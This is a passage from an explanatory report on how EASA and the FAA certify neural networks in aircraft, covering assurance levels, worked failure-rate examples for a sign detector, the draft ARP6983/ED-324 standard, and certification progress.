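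## What authorities ask for and what has been demonstrated at each assurance level

EASA currently accepts neural networks only at assurance levels C and D, and the FAA wants to start with level D. Neither authority has final rules for neural networks. EASA has published detailed guidance and is turning it into regulation, while the FAA settles the requirements with individual manufacturers. A joint industry standard is supposed to bring the two approaches together, but it is behind schedule.

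### What EASA asks of a maker

The most detailed guidance in force is the second issue of EASA's concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (2024). The levels in its title are AI levels, which describe how much authority the user keeps and are separate from the assurance levels A to E.

| AI level | What the system does | User's authority | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
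| 1A | Gathers or analyzes information | Full | Alert for No Entry signs |
| 1B | Supports the user's decisions | Full | Suggesting a radio frequency |
| 2A | Decides or acts, but the user can always override it | Full | Automatic braking at a sign |
| 2B | Shares tasks and decisions with the user | Partial | Virtual copilot |
| 3A | Acts alone, and the user steps in after an alert | Limited | Drone fleet with one supervisor |
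| 3B | Acts without a user | None | Fully autonomous aircraft |

(The two sign examples and the autonomous aircraft are applications of EASA's definitions to systems from earlier sections.)

EASA requires a system with a neural network to be at least as safe as an equivalent conventional one. Besides carrying out the usual safety assessment, the maker must choose performance measures, list the ways the machine-learnt component can fail, identify sources of uncertainty, and plan for inputs outside the operational design domain. The measures must make it possible to estimate the probability of each relevant failure. Where the assessment needs a number, that estimate must be conservative, although EASA acknowledges in a footnote that connecting machine-learning probabilities to safety analysis is still a challenge.

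EASA outlines a possible calculation in nine steps, which closely resembles Pai's. For the No Entry sign detector, with invented test results, it could go like this:

1. Describe the inputs and outputs of the network and of the software that counts its detections.
2. List the failures: missed signs and false alarms.
3. Choose a measure and a provisional limit, such as a miss rate per image of at most 0.124.
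4. Relate the measured result, say a miss rate of 8%, to the probability of the failure.
5. Estimate the generalization gap and set a margin for it, say 1.2 percentage points.
6. Repeat step 4 with the margin included, at a miss rate of 9.2%.
7. Work out how the counting software changes the result. With a confirmation threshold of 6 and independent misses, the system misses 2.9 × 10⁻⁵ of signs.
8. Find the conditions in which the network does unusually badly, and restrict its use or change the design.
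9. Write the resulting safety requirements.

Without the margin, the result in step 7 would be 1.2 × 10⁻⁵. A small margin per image makes the calculated failure rate 2.5 times higher because a failure takes seven misses. Step 7 also assumes that misses are independent, which is doubtful. EASA tells makers who duplicate a function to check that the copies have uncorrelated errors, but the nine steps include no such check for successive images. They do include the search for difficult conditions in step 8, and EASA warns that the estimated errors are only averages.

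In a separate objective, EASA asks for a quantified limit on the generalization gap. Limits calculated from training data are mostly too loose to be useful, but EASA also accepts limits calculated from evaluation data, so developers can meet this objective with an ordinary test set. If the limit is still too large, EASA suggests constraining the training or changing the system's architecture.

Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, engineers from Leonardo, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, summarize the data objectives in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. Makers must define what counts as complete, accurate and correctly labeled data, then verify that their data meet this definition. They must also keep records that link the delivered network to its training run and the original data, and show that converting the network for the aircraft's computer does not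 degrade it.

EASA's demands continue after approval. The maker has to record data in service and decide in advance which measures, thresholds and evaluation periods will reveal a problem. Suppose 100 aircraft with the sign detector make four flights a day and pass two signs per flight. At the permitted rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴, the fleet would miss about five signs in 30 days. This table shows how well two alarm rules would detect that the rate has doubled, if misses are independent and someone notices every one:

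| Evaluation period | Alarm at | False alarm at the permitted rate | Chance of detecting a doubled rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 days | 10 misses | 2.5% | 49% |
| 90 days | 23 misses | 2.2% | 88% |

Detecting even a large change therefore takes months with a small fleet. For a failure that occurs once in 10 million flights, counting failures would be useless as a warning, so the maker would have to monitor a more frequent event, such as disagreements with satellite navigation.

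### What changes with the assurance level

EASA adjusts its objectives to both the AI level and the criticality of the function. The sharpest division is between levels C and B, because EASA will not initially accept machine-learnt components that contain level A or B parts. EASA's reasons are that there is little operating experience and that nobody has yet established how to meet some objectives at the highest levels.

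| Level | Severity in a large airplane | Limit per flight hour | Objectives in DO-178C | EASA's position on networks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| D | Minor | 10⁻³ | 26 | Accepted |
| C | Major | 10⁻⁵ | 62 | Accepted |
| B | Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | 69 | Not yet accepted |
| A | Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | 71 | Not yet accepted |

For ordinary software, the number of objectives increases most between levels D and C. At level D, developers test the program against its high-level requirements. At level C, they must also write detailed requirements, check the code against them, and show that their tests have executed every statement. That last check is uninformative for a neural network. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test case can achieve 100% coverage.

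EASA's restriction applies to the assurance level rather than the severity of the failure. In the FAA's table for light single-engine airplanes, even a catastrophic condition requires only level C, with a limit of 10⁻⁶. If EASA accepted the same pairing, its restriction would not bar neural networks from functions whose failure would be catastrophic in these airplanes, though the rule against single failures would still apply.

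### From guidance to regulation

EASA can make a concept paper binding for a particular project, even though the paper is not law. Its 2022 special condition, *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems*, did this for small airplanes by requiring applicants to meet every applicable objective in the first issue of the concept paper. EASA justified the condition by noting that existing specifications did not adequately cover explainability and ethics.

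On November 10, 2025, EASA published a proposal for general rules, NPA 2025-07, which responds to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the proposal covers AI levels 1 and 2 and both supervised and unsupervised learning. EASA told the trade publisher Halldale, for *Navigating the Runway*, that the proposal initially limits how critical AI systems can be and does not permit certified systems to learn in operation. Developers may retrain a model on the ground and install the new version through a controlled change.

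The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that humans must remain the only decision-makers, and warned against rules that could grant AI even limited authority in safety-critical situations. AI level 2B would allow such authority. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, said in the same article that EASA does not expect to approve any systems at levels 2 or 3A before 2035, so the disagreement may not matter in practice for some time.

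Comments on the proposal closed in March 2026. On September 10, Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal would apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation, such as aircraft certification.

In June, EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue of the concept paper and accepted comments until August 12. The draft extends the guidance to AI level 3, reinforcement learning (in which a system learns by trial and error), and symbolic AI (which works with explicit rules and knowledge). In a September summary of its approach for a conference of Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) called for evidence in proportion to the risk and the reliance placed on a system, but gave no numerical targets and did not raise the limit of level C. At its annual AI conference that month, EASA examined ten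 systems chosen from 50 submissions, including a cockpit assistant that helps crews compare options.

### The joint industry standard

Authorities usually avoid writing technical standards themselves. For ordinary software, both the FAA and EASA accept DO-178C, which an international committee developed. A joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE, an American and a European standards body, has been working on an equivalent for machine learning since 2019. That standard has two names, ARP6983 and ED-324.

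SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA, describes the committee's seventh draft. The first edition will cover only networks trained on labeled examples and then frozen, and only up to level C. It applies to crewed and uncrewed aircraft and to air traffic management, but leaves out information security and human factors.

Engineers still begin the safety assessment with a functional hazard assessment, and they cannot use the standard if the result is higher than level C. Otherwise, they set system-level requirements for performance, data and development and pass them to the machine-learnt component. The severity of a failure determines which objectives apply and what evidence the maker must produce. Bezzecchi and colleagues add that engineers have to integrate the converted network into the larger system and then compare it with the trained network,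 because they can't verify it by checking its software and hardware parts separately.

The draft treats failures much as aviation does for ordinary software. Sensors, processors and memory can fail randomly, so they have failure rates. A deployed network counts as software, which is either "correct and qualified" or "incorrect and not qualified." A correct network may still have open problem reports, which are documented defects that remain at approval. But SAE International and EUROCAE also equate safety in machine learning with meeting set performance thresholds and accepting some errors. These positions are compatible if "correct" means that the network's error rate stays below a required threshold, which someone must derive from the safety objective.

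The committee had received about 1,800 comments in its first SAE ballot and planned to publish the standard, ED-324, in June 2026. That date has passed, and EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists it as a draft, now due on December 31, 2026. The supporting information and worked examples are due in June 2027, so if both dates hold, makers will have to apply the standard for six months without them. EASA had worried that the standard would come too late for its rulemaking, and it published its first proposal before the standard was ready.

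### The FAA's approach

The FAA prefers to learn from real projects before it writes general requirements. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) as a strategy rather than a set of certification rules. Makers should use existing safety processes unless these are clearly inadequate, begin with low-criticality functions, and gain early experience in lower-risk areas such as drones or cargo operations. Like EASA, the FAA will at first consider only networks that do not change after deployment. It also wants makers not to describe AI as if it were a person, because responsibility has to remain with designers and developers.

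When an application raises a new question, the FAA and the applicant record their agreed solution in an issue paper. Collins Aerospace used this process for a function that recommends a cruise altitude to the pilot. In this function, a small neural network replaces an algorithm that needs much more computation. The pilot makes the decision, so the function is only level D. Collins described the network, its operating domain, the training data and the test results, and the FAA approved an issue paper on how to show compliance. The network still had to meet the normal level of assurance.

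Bezzecchi and colleagues conclude that makers can certify new machine-learning methods under existing processes. That conclusion is reasonable for this kind of network but is weak evidence about networks that process camera images. Collins, where Cofer works, had a conventional algorithm that could calculate the right answer for any input, so engineers could generate as many correct labels as they needed, but nobody has such an algorithm for finding a runway in a photograph.

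The FAA objects that the draft joint standard concentrates on how developers work instead of on the finished network. It has named six characteristics for which it expects requirements and evidence. The examples apply them to the sign detector:

| Characteristic | What the maker must examine | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Precision | How closely outputs match the answers in the data | Agreement between detections and labels |
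| Behavior | Outputs inside and outside the operating domain | Response to an image taken at night |
| Expected error | Statistical error in use | Miss rate in operation |
| Level of confidence | How good the calculated output is, statistically | Upper limit on the miss rate |
| Sensitivity | How much a change in the input alters the output | Effect of slightly lower brightness |
| Data completeness | Whether the data cover all valid inputs | Signs in every specified kind of weather |

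EASA asks for much of the same evidence as the FAA, including performance measures, robustness and complete data. The main difference is that EASA includes this evidence in a long list of development objectives, while the FAA wants to judge the deployed network. Bezzecchi and colleagues fear that manufacturers will have to certify the same system twice in different ways, at a cost that could keep networks out of aircraft. They recommend joint pilot projects and wider use of the agreement under which the two authorities recognize each other's findings.

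The FAA has also studied a more radical alternative, known as the Overarching Properties. Instead of completing a list of activities, a maker would have to show that its product has three properties:

- Intent: the behavior that engineers have defined is correct and complete with respect to the behavior that people want.
- Correctness: the product behaves as defined under foreseeable operating conditions.
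- Innocuity: any part of the product that the defined behavior does not require has no unacceptable effect.

This would free makers from objectives that make no sense for networks, such as statement coverage, but it doesn't solve the underlying problems. Showing intent for a runway detector requires a specification of what counts as a runway in an image, which engineers lack. Innocuity is just as hard to show, because nobody can separate the parameters that a network's defined behavior requires from those it doesn't.

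### The runway sign studies

Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues tested the limits of the existing standards by applying them to a network that recognizes airport signs, first at level D in 2021 and then at level C in 2023. Both were research studies, not applications for certification.

In the first, they concluded that a network can meet all the level D objectives if developers follow a suitable workflow. This is plausible because level D mostly concerns behavior visible from outside. Engineers can write a requirement such as "detect this sign at this distance" and test the complete network against it without explaining any individual parameter.

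At level C, the objectives for detailed requirements and code would apply to the network itself, but they have no useful meaning there. Dmitriev and colleagues avoided most of this problem with the design described in the section on redundancy, in which a monitor compares two level D networks. The monitor is conventional software, so developers can meet the remaining level C objectives for it as usual. For the networks, specifications of the image data and controls on how developers manage those data partly replace detailed software requirements.

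EASA might not accept this solution. Its guidance forbids reducing the assurance level of parts within a machine-learnt component, but allows different levels for separate components in one system. Whether two level D networks can support a level C function may therefore depend on whether EASA regards them as one component or two.

The numbers raise a more serious doubt. Suppose each network just meets the limit for a minor condition, 10⁻³, and the pair must meet the limit for a major one, 10⁻⁵. Using the formula for failures in common, p² + β · p, the pair would have these failure rates:

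| Share of failures in common | Both networks fail | Compared with the limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 10⁻⁶ | 10 times better |
| 0.9% | 10⁻⁵ | Just meets it |
| 10% | 10⁻⁴ | 10 times worse |
| 60% | 6 × 10⁻⁴ | 60 times worse |

The last row corresponds to the correlation of about 0.60 that Gottschalk and colleagues measured for image classifiers. Combining two level D parts into a level C function makes sense only if the parts seldom fail together, and the 2023 study did not report how often its networks failed together. The study shows how a maker could satisfy the wording of the standards at level C, but it does not show that the resulting system would be safe enough.

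### What has been certified

In October 2025, the pilots' association AOPA reported that no authority had certified safety-critical AI for civil aviation. It is unclear whether this has changed since.

The best-known candidate is Daedalean's traffic detector. Warwick reported in *First Cockpit Application of Machine Learning Approaches Certification* that Daedalean expected approval by early 2025. In June of that year, the aviation news service AIN (2025) wrote that the company was still working with the FAA and EASA on two level C versions, one for airplanes and one for helicopters.

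Dubois writes in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications* that a runway overrun warning system might be the first AI system EASA certifies. EASA approved such a system for Embraer's E2 airliner in July 2026, according to AIN's *Runway Overrun System Approved for Embraer's E2 Airliner by EASA*. However, AIN mentions only "predictive algorithms," which need not involve machine learning, so this approval is not evidence that EASA has certified a neural network.

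| Level | System | What has happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| D | Collins cruise altitude advice | FAA approved a way to show compliance |
| D | Sign classifier with one network | Research study, 2021 |
| C | Sign classifier with two networks | Research study, 2023 |
| C | Advisory landing guidance | Research flights, 2021 |
| C | Daedalean traffic detector | Certification in progress in 2025 |
| A or B | None | EASA does not yet accept applications |

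The FAA's approval for Collins comes closest to a completed certification. It settles what evidence Collins must provide, but does not by itself authorize installing the function in an aircraft.

### Should a network have to meet a failure rate?

These differences stem from a disagreement about whether authorities should require a numerical failure rate or rely on careful development, as they do for ordinary software. Pai expects makers to need both. The draft standard, which classifies networks as either correct or incorrect, is closer to the approach used for ordinary software.

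Supporters of that position can argue that a network's errors are design errors rather than random failures, and can cite Butler and Finelli, who showed that testing cannot confirm extremely low failure rates. If an authority demanded such a rate, makers would have to derive it from assumptions, and people might trust a calculated 10⁻⁹ more than they should. A network's error rate also changes with the weather and the airport, whereas a hardware failure rate is usually more stable.

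But leaving the number out can make an unsafe design look acceptable. In the per-flight version of the sign example, the total limit of 10⁻³ allows 4 × 10⁻⁴ for missed signs and 6 × 10⁻⁴ for the other parts. If engineers treat the network as correct software and enter zero for its misses, the system seems to have 4 × 10⁻⁴ to spare. They could then choose less reliable hardware that uses up this margin, and the real failure rate would rise to 1.4 × 10⁻³, 40% over the limit.

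A rigorous development process is also weaker evidence for a network than for ordinary software. Authorities trust DO-178C partly because software developed under it has a long service record, and learning assurance has no comparable record. In the landing project, the network did much worse on new runways despite careful inspection of the labels, and only measuring its errors revealed this.

Those measurements were informative because the developers had kept some runways out of the training data. A meaningful failure rate therefore depends on a disciplined process that keeps the test data separate and representative, so authorities must require the process and can choose only whether to require a failure rate as well.

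The case for demanding test evidence is strongest at level C in large airplanes. At level D, makers don't have to show that they meet the limit for minor conditions, and at levels A and B, they could not collect enough test data. At level C, the zero-failure rule requires about 300,000 independent hours or flights, which is expensive but possible if a fleet runs the system in the background without acting on its output. An authority that accepted process evidence alone at this level would give up a test that makers can perform.

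For now, Bezzecchi and colleagues advise makers to develop components that can satisfy the stricter authority on each point. This means documenting the whole learning process for EASA and measuring the finished network's errors for both authorities.
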